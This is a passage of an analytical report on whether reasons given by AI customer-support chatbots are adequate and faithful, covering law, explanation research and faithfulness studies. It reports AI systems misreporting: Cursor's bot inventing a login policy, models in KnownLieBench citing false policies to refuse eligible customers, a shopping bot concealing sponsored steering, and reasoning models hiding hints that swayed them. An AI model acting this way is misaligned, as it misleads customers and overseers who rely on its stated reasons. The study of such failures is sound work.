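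The headset reply is accurate, so *Moffatt* wouldn't help that customer. EU law on unfair commercial practices might come closer to helping. It prohibits even factually correct statements if they are likely to deceive the average consumer about matters such as their right to a refund, and this leads the consumer to make a choice they wouldn't otherwise have made. A customer could argue that "because the refund window has closed" hid the repair-first instruction. The shop would probably answer that on day 34 the customer had no right to a refund under its policy. That seems a good answer, though it would be false on day 20.

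### The headset and the loan

The table assumes that both invented companies operate wherever the rule applies.

| Rule | Status in October 2026 | What the headset shop must explain | What the bank must explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 50 | Applies since 2 August 2026 | That the customer is talking to an AI | The same |
| Singapore's guidelines | Voluntary | Nothing, though the shop could publish an info card | Nothing, though the bank could publish an info card |
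| Directive 2023/2673 | National rules due since 19 June 2026 | Nothing | Nothing about a refusal |
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | Applies since 2018 | Probably nothing about the decision | On request, which data it used and how |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Probably no effect before 2 December 2027 | Nothing | The AI's role and the main elements of the decision |
| Digital Services Act, Article 17 | Applies since 2024 | Nothing | Nothing |
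| Regulation B (US) | In force | Nothing | The specific, principal reasons |

The GDPR entry for the headset is the most debatable. The chatbot used personal data (the purchase date), and the small sum doesn't rule out the GDPR right, since CK's contract cost only 10 euros a month. But being refused a phone contract because of a credit profile seems more serious than having to accept a repair. And the Austrian court asked the CJEU how to explain such a decision, not whether it was serious enough to need explaining. If the GDPR right covered the headset case, the shop would have trouble leaving out the repair-first instruction, which is arguably part of the procedure it actually applied.

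The bank has much more to explain. A better reply might be: "Our automated scoring system turned down your application, mainly because repayments on your other loans take up 45% of your income. At 35%, it would have approved the same application. You can ask a member of staff to review the decision." An EU customer could still ask which other data the system had used. A US lender could write only "excessive obligations in relation to income", one of the sample reasons in Regulation B.

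A chatbot can write this reply honestly only if the scoring system sends it the main factors behind the score. If it receives only the word "declined", it can either repeat something vague about lending criteria or produce a specific reason that sounds right but may be false. Much of the work of complying therefore has to happen before the chatbot writes anything.

### Do written rules produce better explanations?

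Phrases such as "clear and meaningful" leave much of the interpretation to the people who build the systems. In *Policy alone is probably not the solution* (2025), Nahar, Abba Omar and colleagues tested what developers do with such wording. Their participants were 194 graduate students on a software engineering and machine learning course, most of whom had some experience in the field. They had to explain a hypothetical device that checks photographs of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. Each participant spent about eight hours writing a general description of the device and an explanation of a single diagnosis.

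In the first experiment, 124 participants each received one of six policy texts at random. The short version was one sentence adapted from the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, which calls for plain language and for explanations that are "clear, timely, and accessible". The long version added a list of specific requirements. Both versions came in three forms, with the purpose given as human-AI collaboration, given as human dignity, or left out. Participants assessed their own compliance, which didn't affect their grade.

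The wording of the policy made little difference. Participants tended to report the model's accuracy whether or not their policy required it, and they rarely named the organisation responsible for the device, although every version required that. Many also claimed to have complied when they clearly hadn't, so a company's own assessment of its explanations may be unreliable.

In the second experiment, 70 participants received the long policy and a rubric that gave marks for following it. Compliance rose on almost every requirement, but only 20% stated which personal data the device had used, and 47.1% explained how to report misuse or harm. The policy also required an eighth-grade reading level for untrained users. Only four explanations of a diagnosis met it, and no participant met it in both documents.

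Nahar and colleagues also judged whether nurses and patients would understand the results, and thought 88% of the solutions required expertise in machine learning. Grading didn't improve this. One participant explained a diagnosis by printing a row of numbers, one for each pixel along the top edge of the photograph. The researchers looked for four kinds of failure, and grading clearly reduced only one, which was ignoring how people would use the explanation in practice.

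The two experiments took place in different semesters, and participants in the second knew they were writing for nurses and patients, whereas those in the first had to choose their readers. Either difference, rather than the grading, could explain some of the improvement. However, the second experiment left out the requirement to name the responsible organisation, and compliance with it didn't rise, which suggests that the grading did matter. The researchers judged the explanations themselves and didn't test them on nurses or patients.

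Support chatbots are also a rather different case, because their developers usually write instructions from which a model generates each explanation, and a support team should know its customers better than these students knew patients. But chatbot explanations, too, could easily meet the requirements without being good. If a rubric gives one point for mentioning the policy and another for mentioning the customer's data, every reply may include both without being any easier to understand.

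A few participants wrote explanations that patients could use. One told the patient that the scan showed a serious condition in which abnormal blood vessels grow in the retina, that this could lead to blindness, and that they should see an eye specialist urgently. Most of the other explanations for patients didn't say what to do next.

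## What must a stated reason contain to be adequate?

The law largely leaves companies to work out what a good explanation contains. Philosophers and psychologists have studied the question for much longer, and *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) surveys more than 250 of their publications to advise people who build AI systems.

Miller's central finding is that people who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened instead of something else. He calls the event the fact and the alternative the foil. Suppose someone asks why Elizabeth opened the door. "Because she was hot" is a good answer if the foil is leaving the door closed, but a poor one if the foil is turning on the air conditioning, because being hot would explain that equally well.

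Support replies can fail in the same way. "Your warranty covers a repair" explains why the invented headset shop offers a repair instead of nothing, but not why it won't give the refund the customer asked for. "The refund window has closed" explains that, but it wouldn't satisfy someone who wanted a replacement. In everyday conversation the listener often has to guess the foil, but support customers tend to state it, so a chatbot should rarely miss it.

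Contrastive questions are also easier to answer, because only the differences between the fact and the foil matter. The headset's purchase date affects whether the customer gets a repair or a refund, but its price and colour don't.

*Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (Merhout and Inclezan, 2026) turns this idea into a procedure for software that follows written policies. Its example program schedules hospital nurses under 20 policies, and each violation adds penalty points. Ignoring a nurse's preference adds three, while understaffing a shift adds five plus one for each missing nurse. When a user asks why the program made a particular assignment, the program works out what would have happened without that assignment and looks for policies that the alternative would have violated. The explanation is that the program made the assignment to avoid that violation.

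For the headset, this method would identify both the repair-first instruction and the 30-day limit, because a refund would have broken both. But the method needs every policy to be written in a formal language with a penalty attached, and support chatbots usually get their policies in ordinary prose.

### Saying enough but not too much

People rarely expect to hear every cause of an event. They expect one or two, and which ones are useful depends on what the listener already knows. Miller follows the psychologist Denis Hilton in treating explanation as a kind of conversation, subject to four maxims from the philosopher Paul Grice:

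- Quality: don't say what you believe to be false or lack evidence for.
- Quantity: say as much as the listener needs, and no more.
- Relation: be relevant.
- Manner: be clear, brief and orderly.

In one experiment that Miller describes, participants read a police report about George, who faced an assault charge after a school fight. They had to explain the assault to someone who already knew about George, about the circumstances of the fight, or about neither. Participants tended to choose causes they thought the listener didn't know about. The headset customer already knows the headset is broken, may have forgotten the 30-day limit, and can't know about the repair-first instruction.

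Irrelevant details do some harm. When participants in another study predicted a student's grades from his weekly study hours, adding unrelated details made their predictions less extreme. This effect disappeared when the researchers said they had picked the details at random, which suggests that people normally assume whatever they are told is relevant. A paragraph about the shop's commitment to quality could therefore distract the headset customer from the purchase date.

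Miller also notes that a convincing explanation might win trust better than the true cause would. That possibility is a good reason not to judge a support reply by whether the customer accepts it.

### What would have changed the outcome

A counterfactual explanation describes what would have had to be different for the outcome to change. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of a loan applicant who is refused with an income of £30,000 and would have been accepted with £45,000. In general, the explanation states that a system returned result *p* because certain variables had the values *v*, and that it would have returned *p′* if those values had been *v′* and everything else had stayed the same. Ideally *v′* is as close to *v* as possible.

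Wachter and colleagues argue that companies can explain what would have to change for a decision to come out differently without revealing how their systems work internally. They want explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better result next time. The smallest change that would alter the decision isn't always the most useful one to mention, partly because some things are easier to change than others.

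The obvious counterfactual for the broken headset is that the customer could have had a refund four days earlier. The customer can't act on this now, and it's misleading because the chatbot would still have offered a repair first even then.

Huang and Grote (2026) point out in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* that changing a future decision and overturning a past one require different information. Telling a rejected job applicant that one more internship would have led to an interview helps with the next application. But to contest the rejection, the applicant needs information that gives sufficient grounds to demand that the employer revoke it. They think counterfactuals are an inefficient way to find errors in data or computation.

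Suppose the headset shop has recorded the wrong purchase date. A customer who is told the recorded date can compare it with the receipt, while one who is told only that they are four days late may not suspect a mistake. Huang and Grote suggest letting people test a limited number of their own counterfactuals. A headset customer who tried "What if it had broken on day 20?" would see that the chatbot still suggested a repair.

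Counterfactuals can also be false. *XABPs* (Fettke, Fournier and colleagues, 2025) includes a detailed explanation from an AI system that evaluates suppliers. One supplier, GreenBox Logistics, scores 4.05 out of 10, below the threshold of 5. The explanation includes a score and justification for each of four criteria, recommended improvements, and a claim that meeting the compliance requirements would raise the total to 6.3. But compliance makes up only 25% of the total, so raising that score from 3 to the maximum of 10 would bring the total to 5.8, which is enough to pass but less than the claimed 6.3.

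### Rubrik's Cube

*Rubrik's Cube* (Galvan-Sosa, Gaudeau and colleagues, 2025) offers Rubrik, a general rubric for explanations of a choice between options. It borrows from how teachers mark essays and sorts explanations into three types, each of which includes everything in the type before it.

| Type | Necessary parts | What makes it good |
|---|---|---|
| Commentary | An action (the choice made) and a reason | Correct grammar, suitable words, clear links between sentences, conciseness, appropriateness for the audience, coherence |
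| Justification | The above, plus evidence | The above, plus plausible evidence |
| Argument | The above, plus emotional appeals or qualifiers, such as hedges | The above, plus a clear stance |

Raters first specify the task, the audience and the purpose of the explanation. They then answer a series of yes-or-no questions and stop at the first failure. If the action or the reason is missing, the explanation has no type. If it has both but fails any of the six quality checks for a commentary, it is a bad commentary, even if it also gives excellent evidence.

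Galvan-Sosa and colleagues collected about 26,000 explanations from seven people and six language models. The tasks were to predict how a passage continues, identify logical fallacies, answer reading-comprehension questions and grade essays by people learning English. Two human experts and OpenAI's GPT-4o then applied the rubric to a sample. Most explanations were justifications, and few were bad.

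Bad explanations written by a language model mainly lacked conciseness, while those written by people more often lacked coherence. Most of the bad explanations were commentaries, partly because six of the eight quality checks come at the commentary stage.

In three of the four tasks, people and models tended to write commentaries when they chose the wrong answer and justifications when they chose the right one. But on the fallacy questions, the models tended to write arguments, the richest type of explanation, when they were wrong, so a fuller explanation is not a reliable sign of a correct choice.

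Rubrik doesn't measure everything that matters in a support reply. Galvan-Sosa and colleagues left out fidelity and transparency because these concern the inner workings of AI models and are too specific for a general rubric. They also say the rubric isn't meant to judge whether an explanation is true. If the headset chatbot had invented the 30-day limit, its reply could still count as a good justification, because the evidence only has to be plausible.

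Two other features of Rubrik fit customer support poorly. Rubrik treats repeating information from the question as redundant, so a reply could lose marks for giving a purchase date the customer had already mentioned, even though repeating it shows which date the system used. Rubrik also treats hedges as a sign of persuasion, but in a support reply "I don't know whether a manager would agree" may just be honest.

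### Can the customer do anything with it?

Information is actionable if it supports some practical step. Mansi, Kim and Riedl (2026), in *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI*, interviewed nine doctors and five teachers about imagined AI systems that recommended drug doses or placed students in computer science courses. They asked what information the participants would want and how they would use it. From the interviews, they catalogued 12 categories of information and 60 actions.

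Mansi and colleagues sort the actions into three groups: using the AI system (such as opening a patient's record), doing something outside it (such as phoning a pharmacist), and changing one's mind. One doctor said that seeing which variables a model had used would make them "trust the application more", but conceded that this was "not an active verb". Counting changes of mind as actions makes the idea of actionability rather weak, because a convincing but false reason would then be actionable too. A better test for a support reply is whether the reason lets the customer do something they couldn't otherwise have done.

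The doctors and teachers were also making decisions about other people, so they resemble support workers more than customers. Fettke and colleagues also treat customers, staff and auditors as separate readers. They think a system should be able to explain why it escalated a customer's request instead of resolving it at the first level of support.

### Six parts of an adequate reason

The list below is a synthesis. None of the sources proposes these six parts together or tests the combination on support customers.

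| Part | In the invented headset case | Main source |
|---|---|---|
| The rule | Refunds close after 30 days, and the shop offers repair first | The tax-cut example that Wachter and colleagues quote |
| The fact that meets it | The customer bought the headset 34 days ago | The same example, and the evidence part in Galvan-Sosa and colleagues' rubric |
| The link between them | 34 days is more than 30 | The coherence check in the same rubric |
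| Why not the alternative | Why the customer can't have a refund | Miller; Merhout and Inclezan |
| What remains uncertain | Whether a manager would make an exception | Grice's maxim of quality, as Miller presents it |
| How to contest it | Whom to ask, and which facts to check | Huang and Grote; Mansi and colleagues on actionability |

The tax-cut example comes from early research on rule-based AI. When asked why a tax cut is appropriate, the system answers that a tax cut requires high inflation and trade deficits, and that both are present. This answer contains the rule and the facts, and the link is obvious.

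Some of these parts are already compulsory in certain settings. For example, EU marketplaces must give the facts and appeal options when they remove a listing. Few replies need all six parts. When the chatbot grants a request, the customer usually has nothing to contest.

### Four replies to the headset customer

All four replies are invented, and the last assumes that the shop lets its chatbot mention the repair-first instruction.

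| Reply | Text | What the customer gains |
|---|---|---|
| No reason | "Please send your headset in for repair." | An instruction |
| Short reason | "Please send your headset in for repair, because the refund window has closed." | An answer to the request for a refund |
| Rule and facts | "Our refund window is 30 days, and our records show that you bought the headset 34 days ago, so it is too late for a standard refund. Your two-year warranty covers a repair. Please send the headset in." | Figures to check against the receipt and the published policy |
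| Full reason | The previous reply, plus: "Even within those 30 days, we offer a repair before any refund. I can't approve exceptions, and I don't know whether a manager would make one. If you'd like to ask, or if the purchase date is wrong, tell me and I'll pass your case on." | The other obstacle to a refund, and a way to challenge the decision |

The short reason is useful to a customer who remembers the policy and the purchase date. The third reply also helps a customer who remembers neither, makes a wrong date easier to spot, and explains why the shop can offer a repair.

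The sentence about offering repairs first matters because a manager who excused the four days might still insist on a repair. A customer who read only the third reply could spend an hour arguing about the deadline before learning about the repair-first rule. With the full reply, the customer can ask for an exception to both rules or decide that it isn't worth the effort. The sentence's usefulness to the customer doesn't show that the repair-first instruction produced the suggestion.

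Under Rubrik, the reply with no reason has no type, the short one is a commentary, and the third is a justification. The fullest reply could rank below or above the third. A rater who found its repair-first sentence excessive would have to call the whole reply a bad commentary, while one who accepted the sentence might call the reply an argument because it includes a hedge.

### Brief or complete?

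In a study that Miller reviews, Kulesza and colleagues tested this trade-off with song recommendations. They varied how sound the explanations were (whether they were correct) and how complete (whether they covered all the causes). Completeness did more than soundness to help people understand the recommender, although complete but unsound explanations reduced trust. People liked sound but incomplete explanations least, and asked for more clarification when given them. The researchers advised being sound, being complete and not overwhelming people, but Miller observes that the last of these conflicts with the other two.

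People use a music service every week, so they benefit from learning how it picks songs. The headset customer may never use the chatbot again and mainly wants to know about one refund, so completeness is less valuable in support. However, the chatbot's original reply is at best sound but incomplete, and the study suggests that leaving things out may just lead to more questions.

The full headset reply is under 90 words, so its content matters more than its length. If the shop mentioned its repair centre's awards instead of its repair-first policy, the reply would be just as long but worse.

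A practical rule is to keep anything that could change what the customer does next. This rule keeps the repair-first policy and the offer to pass the case on. The arithmetic can go, because most people can see that 34 is more than 30. But a company shouldn't be the only judge of what matters, since its interests can differ from the customer's.

### When a full reason doesn't fit

Trivial suggestions rarely need a reason. If the chatbot suggests turning the headset off and on again, the customer can try it faster than they can read an explanation. According to Miller, people tend to ask for explanations when something surprises them, and a system that explains every decision unprompted may become distracting. A rubric that requires a reason for every suggested action would encourage clutter. But a factory reset that deletes the customer's saved settings isn't trivial, even if it also takes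 only one button press.

Reasons that would help fraudsters are harder to handle. Wachter and colleagues list the risk of people gaming a system among companies' motives for withholding details. In another invented case, the shop sends refund requests to a human reviewer if the customer has made three claims in 90 days. A counterfactual explanation would be especially risky here because it would show fraudsters that they could avoid review by making only two claims in that period. Letting customers test their own counterfactuals, as Huang and Grote suggest, could also reveal the limit, although capping the number of tests would reduce this risk.

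The shop could say that the customer's claims history triggered the review and keep the exact limit secret. An honest customer would then know to check whether the history includes someone else's claims. The shop should let that customer see the recorded claims, because seeing three claims on file reveals much less than knowing that the limit is three. The shop has no reason to hide the 30-day refund window, which it publishes so that customers can meet it.

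Wachter and colleagues' counterfactual approach often lets a company keep its rules confidential. For example, a loan applicant can learn that a higher income would have helped without seeing the scoring formula. The approach works less well in the headset case, where an honest counterfactual would reveal the repair-first instruction.

If the shop insists on secrecy, the chatbot could say, "The refund window has closed. Other shop rules that I can't share also affect what I offer." That is less useful than the full reply, but the customer learns that the deadline isn't the only consideration and can ask a manager about the rest. Giving only the deadline would be worse, because the customer wouldn't know to ask.

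Sometimes the record doesn't show the cause, as when the PersonaChatBench account listed the removal of a customer's free-returns service only as an error. Grice's maxim of quality rules out guessing at the cause. Miller also reports a finding that helps here, which is that the wording of a reason can show whether the speaker shares the belief behind an action. "She went back because the key is in the house" suggests that the speaker agrees the key is there, whereas "because she thinks the key is in the house" leaves this open.

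A chatbot can use the same device to separate what the record shows from what happened. It might say, "Our record lists the removal as a mistake but doesn't show how it happened. I've restored the service." This reply gives the known fact, what the record doesn't show, and the result.

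## Is the stated reason the one that produced the reply?

A reply can contain every part of an adequate reason and still misstate why the chatbot suggested the action. In the invented headset case, the repair-first instruction may have determined the suggestion before the purchase date had any effect. This can happen without anyone lying or the system malfunctioning.

### How the reason and the actual basis come apart

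One cause is the order in which a language model writes. By the time the headset chatbot has written "Please send your headset in for repair, because", it has already picked the action, and the rest of the sentence only has to fit that action. The purchase date may have influenced the choice of repair, but the model could finish the sentence the same way if the instruction alone had determined that choice.

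Putting the reason before the action might help, but it doesn't guarantee that the stated reason is the one that produced the reply. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites research on models that settle on an answer early and then keep writing reasoning steps for show.

An instruction the customer never sees can also decide the action, sometimes in a way its author didn't intend. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, built software that finds odd replies, edits the prompt, and generates new replies to see whether the oddity persists. In one case, a model made up a file name when it called another program because a line in its instructions told it to respond with "NO other text". Without that line, the model pointed out that the file was missing. The instruction didn't mention file names, so even someone who had read it could easily have missed its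 effect.

Some instructions tell the chatbot to hide their influence. In an experiment in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), a shopping chatbot steered people towards sponsored products. People were less likely to notice the steering when the chatbot's instructions also told it to conceal it.

In other systems, a separate component picks the action and passes it to the language model, which has to explain a choice it didn't make. Sometimes the model cites a rule that doesn't exist, as when a financial-services chatbot invented an "audit restriction".

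### CARRE: one program chooses and another explains

Kim, Park and Cho (2026), in *CARRE*, describe a prototype for telecom companies that want to keep customers who are likely to leave. It gives a support worker a suggested action and two or three sentences on why that action suits the customer. They tested it on a public IBM dataset of 7,043 customers. It works like this:

1. A search compares the customer's profile with six possible actions and keeps the five best matches. The six are a price discount, a one-year contract, a two-year contract, automatic payment, online security and technical support.
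2. An optimiser simulates each of the five by editing the customer's record and recalculating the probability that the customer leaves. It picks the action with the best score after costs.
3. Separately, OpenAI's GPT-4o reads the profile and applies a fixed list of rules to label the customer's likely reason for leaving, such as "payment friction". It also proposes an action of its own.
4. GPT-4o then receives the label and the optimiser's action, and writes the explanation.

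The optimiser's score is

score = fall in predicted risk − 0.25 × (cost of the action ÷ highest cost)

The costs are relative weights that the researchers chose, from 1.0 for automatic payment to 3.5 for the two-year contract.

In early experiments, the model could see at step 3 the action chosen by the optimiser. It tended to work backwards from that action instead of applying the rules to the profile. Kim, Park and Cho call this "reverse-reasoning bias", though they don't report how often it happened. They fixed it by hiding the action until step 4.

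That makes the label independent of the action. The optimiser also selects the action without using the label, so a reason based on the label can't explain why the optimiser selected that action. Step 4 connects two results that the system reached separately.

GPT-4o's own plan matched the optimiser's action in only 3 of 135 cases. In 46 cases it had proposed no action, partly because some labels have no suitable action among the six. In the other 89, only 10 plans were of the same general kind as the optimiser's action. The optimiser chose the two-year contract in 99 of the 135 cases.

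One customer had a rolling monthly contract, had been with the company for seven months, and paid by electronic check. GPT-4o labelled the problem as payment friction and proposed automatic payment, which seems sensible. The optimiser instead chose a two-year contract, which lowered the predicted probability of leaving by 0.330 and scored 0.080 after the cost penalty of 0.25. GPT-4o then wrote this explanation of the choice: "A 2-Year Contract addresses payment friction with a more stable, predictable billing cycle."

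This is a poor reason regardless of its origin. In the optimiser's simulation, the two-year contract changes only the contract field, so the customer would still pay by electronic check. A support worker who repeated the explanation would be promising to fix a problem that the suggested action does not address.

The suggested action also depends on the weight of 0.25 on cost, which GPT-4o doesn't receive when it writes the explanation. When Kim, Park and Cho doubled this weight in a test on 313 high-risk customers, the optimiser switched almost entirely to low-cost actions, mainly automatic payment. So a manager could change the action suggested to most customers by adjusting one setting, and GPT-4o would presumably write a reason for the new suggestion too.

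### How well CARRE's explanations scored

Two judge models rated the 135 explanations from 1 to 5:

| Criterion | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 4.02 | 4.04 |
| Coherence | 4.24 | 4.47 |
| Actionability | 4.45 | 5.00 |

"Faithfulness" here means agreement with the customer's data, which is closer to groundedness. GPT-4o was rating its own writing, and Llama's actionability ratings averaged 5.00, so they didn't separate good explanations from bad ones.

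Both judges noticed strained reasoning in the payment-friction explanation and gave it 3 for faithfulness and 3 for coherence. But they gave 5 on every criterion to a fluent explanation based on the wrong label. The customer had joined three months earlier on a rolling monthly contract, which should have counted as a contract risk under the study's rules. GPT-4o applied the rules in the wrong order and chose "low engagement" instead. Kim, Park and Cho conclude that the judges' scores measure surface quality.

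Next, a script compared factual claims in the explanations with the customers' records. It found 66 claims it could check, about contract types, payment methods, charges and how long customers had been with the company, and none contradicted the records. However, this result covers only 55 of the 135 explanations, because the other 80 contained nothing the script could check.

Four people also rated explanations, but they agreed so little that Kim, Park and Cho discarded the ratings. Krippendorff's alpha ranged from 0.003 to 0.175, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means the agreement expected by chance.

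None of these checks compares an explanation with the optimiser's score, which is the basis for the action. The scores are available, so CARRE could easily give a more faithful reason, such as "Of the options considered, a two-year contract gives the largest predicted fall in this customer's risk of leaving, after costs." That would be useful to a support worker. It might put a customer off, but it would show them whose interests the suggestion serves.

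### Cursor's invented login policy

In April 2025, users of Cursor, Anysphere's AI coding assistant, found that switching between devices logged them out. *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025) reports that users who contacted support got an email from "Sam" describing the logouts as "expected behavior" under a new login policy. According to eWeek, the email said that Cursor worked with "one device per subscription as a core security feature".

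Sam was a chatbot, and the policy didn't exist. The story spread quickly among developers, and some reportedly cancelled their subscriptions. Michael Truell, Anysphere's co-founder, apologised on Reddit for an "incorrect response from a front-line AI support bot" and told users they could use several machines.

The real cause of the logouts appears to have been a race condition, a fault that depends on the timing of events. It created unwanted login sessions on slow connections, according to a report in The Register quoted in Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy*. Anysphere fixed the fault, refunded the developer who reported it, and began labelling AI-written support emails.

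The invented policy was plausible because Anysphere had recently changed how it secured login sessions, and many software companies limit the number of devices a customer can use. A customer couldn't easily disprove it, since a company can have a policy that isn't on its website.

It's harder to say whether the reason was unfaithful. The chatbot may have guessed that such a policy existed and told customers to accept the logouts because of that guess. If so, the reason was false but roughly matched how the chatbot had arrived at its reply. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) notes that a wrong answer can come with a faithful explanation. Or the chatbot may have produced the reassuring answer first and the policy afterwards. The reports don't show which happened, but either way the reply fails on groundedness, because no real document could have supported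 the policy.

### Inventing a policy for the company's benefit

Cursor had nothing obvious to gain from its chatbot's mistake. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) introduces KnownLieBench, which tests what happens when a company would gain from a false reason. The test covers eight areas of customer service, including retail refunds, security deposits and health-insurance claims.

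Each case has a written policy and a customer record. In 64 of the 112 cases, the customer meets the policy's conditions. Before the conversation starts, the model answers a neutral question about what the policy gives this customer. The test scores the conversation only if the model answers correctly, so later falsehoods are less likely to come from ignorance.

The chatbot then talks to a simulated customer who can look up the policy. The chatbot's private instructions include a business goal that favours refusing the customer, but don't tell it to lie. A judge model looks for false claims, and counts one only if it can quote the chatbot's exact words.

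Some of the 18 models rarely made false claims under this pressure, while others made them in several areas. In five of the eight areas, the models most often did this by citing a false policy. The paper gives the example of a chatbot that has information showing a customer can have a refund to their card, but refuses by inventing a rule about opened packages.

The invented headset reply would pass this test. The refund window has closed by day 34, so the chatbot has made no false claim, even though a hidden instruction pushed it towards the same outcome. The same reply on day 20 would have failed. Because the test only looks for lies, it can't detect when a true statement had no influence on the decision.

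### Do models mention what influenced them?

Researchers have studied this question by planting a known influence in a prompt and checking whether the model mentions it. In a 2023 study described in *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Turpin and colleagues added biasing features, such as a suggested answer from a supposed expert, to prompts for difficult reasoning tasks. These features swayed the models' answers, but the models' step-by-step explanations didn't mention them.

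Anthropic's 2025 study, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, applied a similar method to reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. It added six types of hint to multiple-choice questions. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had influenced its answer 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* presents the 25% figure as covering only some types of hint. After further training taught models to exploit hints more often, they mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time.

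Young repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-R1 and 11 other models whose weights are public. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint, then again with each of six hints that pointed to a wrong answer. Young counted a hint as influential if the model switched to that wrong answer, which happened 10,276 times. Another model judged whether the written reasoning acknowledged relying on the hint.

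| Hint | Acknowledged in the reasoning |
|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| A data tag lists this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% |

The sixth hint moved the wrong answer to the top of the list. It rarely worked, and Young left it out of this comparison.

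The overall rate was 69.7%, but individual models ranged from 39.7% (ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash) to 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale). Larger models weren't clearly better.

DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly double its result in Anthropic's study. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, the judge was more lenient, and the model may have changed between the studies. A second way of judging the same reasoning raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%. These percentages depend so much on the method that applying any of them to a support chatbot would be unwise.

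Customers usually see only the final answer, where the results were much worse. Using a rough keyword search, Young found references to the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0%. Young takes this as evidence that models suppress what they know. But the prompt told models to select exactly one answer, so they may have omitted the hint simply because they replied with little more than a letter.

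A company's instructions also differ from these hints in that the model is supposed to follow them and may have been told to keep them confidential. I therefore expect replies to omit such instructions at least as often as they omit the hints, though none of these experiments measured that.

Mentioning a fact doesn't prove that it affected the decision, either. In *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026), researchers changed facts in scenarios about whether to deploy a system. When they raised a probability, Claude Sonnet 4.6 acknowledged the increase in 92–97% of its explanations but changed its decision in only 30% of cases. The model may have considered the new figure and found it insufficient, but it would often be wrong to treat every fact in its explanation as a cause of the decision.

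### Does the named obstacle do any work?

In the headset reply, the stated reason is an obstacle to the customer's preferred option. In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, Rastogi (2026) tested reasons of this kind by removing the obstacle. Models read a question and several short profiles, chose one profile, and said what another one lacked. Rastogi then added the missing information to the rejected profile and asked the models again.

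In one example, Llama 3.1 8B was asked which of two films had the director who died later. It rejected *The Hole in the Wall* on the grounds that the film's profile didn't mention the director's death. Rastogi added a sentence saying the director had died in 2010, and the model switched to that film, citing the new sentence. When Rastogi instead added an irrelevant sentence about Chilean football, the model kept its original answer. The stated reason therefore seems to have influenced the answer in this case.

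The overall results are less clear. With three small models and four options, adding the missing fact changed the choice more often than adding an irrelevant sentence. Among questions where only one of the two additions changed the choice, it was the missing fact about 3.6 times as often as the irrelevant sentence (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 8.3). But the difference wasn't statistically significant with three other models, or with the original three when they had six options.

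The most robust result was that the irrelevant sentences were more likely to make a model switch to a profile it had named as rejected than to one it had never mentioned. So a change of answer isn't enough to show that the named fact mattered, because simply adding text to an option that was already a close rival may have some effect.

In a pilot, about 32% of the specific complaints were false, because the profile contained the supposedly missing fact. In customer support, the equivalent would be refusing a refund for lack of a receipt when one is attached.

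Most of these models were much smaller than the ones companies are likely to use for support, and the questions were about film and biography. The experiments give some evidence that a stated obstacle can influence the choice, but they don't justify assuming that it usually does.

### Is a good justification enough?

Some people would say that it doesn't matter much whether the stated reason produced the reply, as long as the reason is a good one. A shop assistant might offer repairs out of habit and, when a customer objects, correctly cite the store's policy. The policy justifies the offer even though it didn't prompt it. The customer mainly needs to know whether to accept the offer, and the policy is more useful for deciding that than the assistant's psychology.

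Herrewijnen and colleagues make a version of this argument for language models. They doubt that a model can report how it reached a decision, because the model produces the explanation by the same process as the decision and has no separate access to that process. They suggest treating a model's explanations as arguments to evaluate, and judging them partly by whether they support good decisions.

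But in the same paper, they write that "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon", and that in high-stakes settings a fluent but unfaithful explanation may mislead people more than having none. This is hard to reconcile with their earlier position. If an explanation is an argument that people can check completely, they can safely act on it wherever it came from. The warning makes more sense for explanations that people can check only in part, which probably includes most of those customers receive.

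The shopping experiment offers some support for the relaxed view. A large majority of the participants who had chosen to keep their book still wanted it after the researchers revealed how the chatbot had steered them. They may have received good reasons to like the book. But people also tend to stick with their choices, so this result doesn't show that the steering was harmless.

In the invented headset case, the justification works well for the narrow question of whether the shop may refuse a standard refund. The customer can confirm that the refund window has closed, which allows the shop to refuse regardless of what led the chatbot to suggest a repair.

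The stated reason was enough to justify refusing the refund, but it didn't tell the customer what to expect next time. If the customer buys a second headset and reports a fault promptly, the chatbot will still suggest a repair first.

An unfaithful reason can also hide unequal treatment. The shop's system might quietly waive the 30-day limit for customers who spend a lot, and tell everyone else who asks late that "the refund window has closed". Each refusal is justified under the published policy, and the customer can verify it. But the deadline doesn't explain why one customer gets a refund on day 34 and another doesn't. A reviewer who only checks whether each refusal has a good reason won't find the problem.

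I think this is the strongest argument for caring about faithfulness. A justification is enough when the rule leaves no discretion and the company applies it to everyone. If the company can make exceptions, or if the customer will use the reason to plan what to do next, what actually produced the reply matters too.

The relaxed view also doesn't excuse the worst replies, which fail as arguments regardless of where they came from. Cursor's invented policy justified nothing, and CARRE's two-year contract didn't address the payment problem it was supposed to solve.

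The headset chatbot could avoid part of the problem by dropping the word "because", which states a connection the chatbot may not be able to confirm. The reply "You're past the 30-day refund window. I can offer you a repair under warranty" gives two facts without saying that one led to the other. Many customers would assume the connection anyway, so a reply that also mentions the repair-first rule is still better.

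## How can a stated reason be checked against its actual basis?

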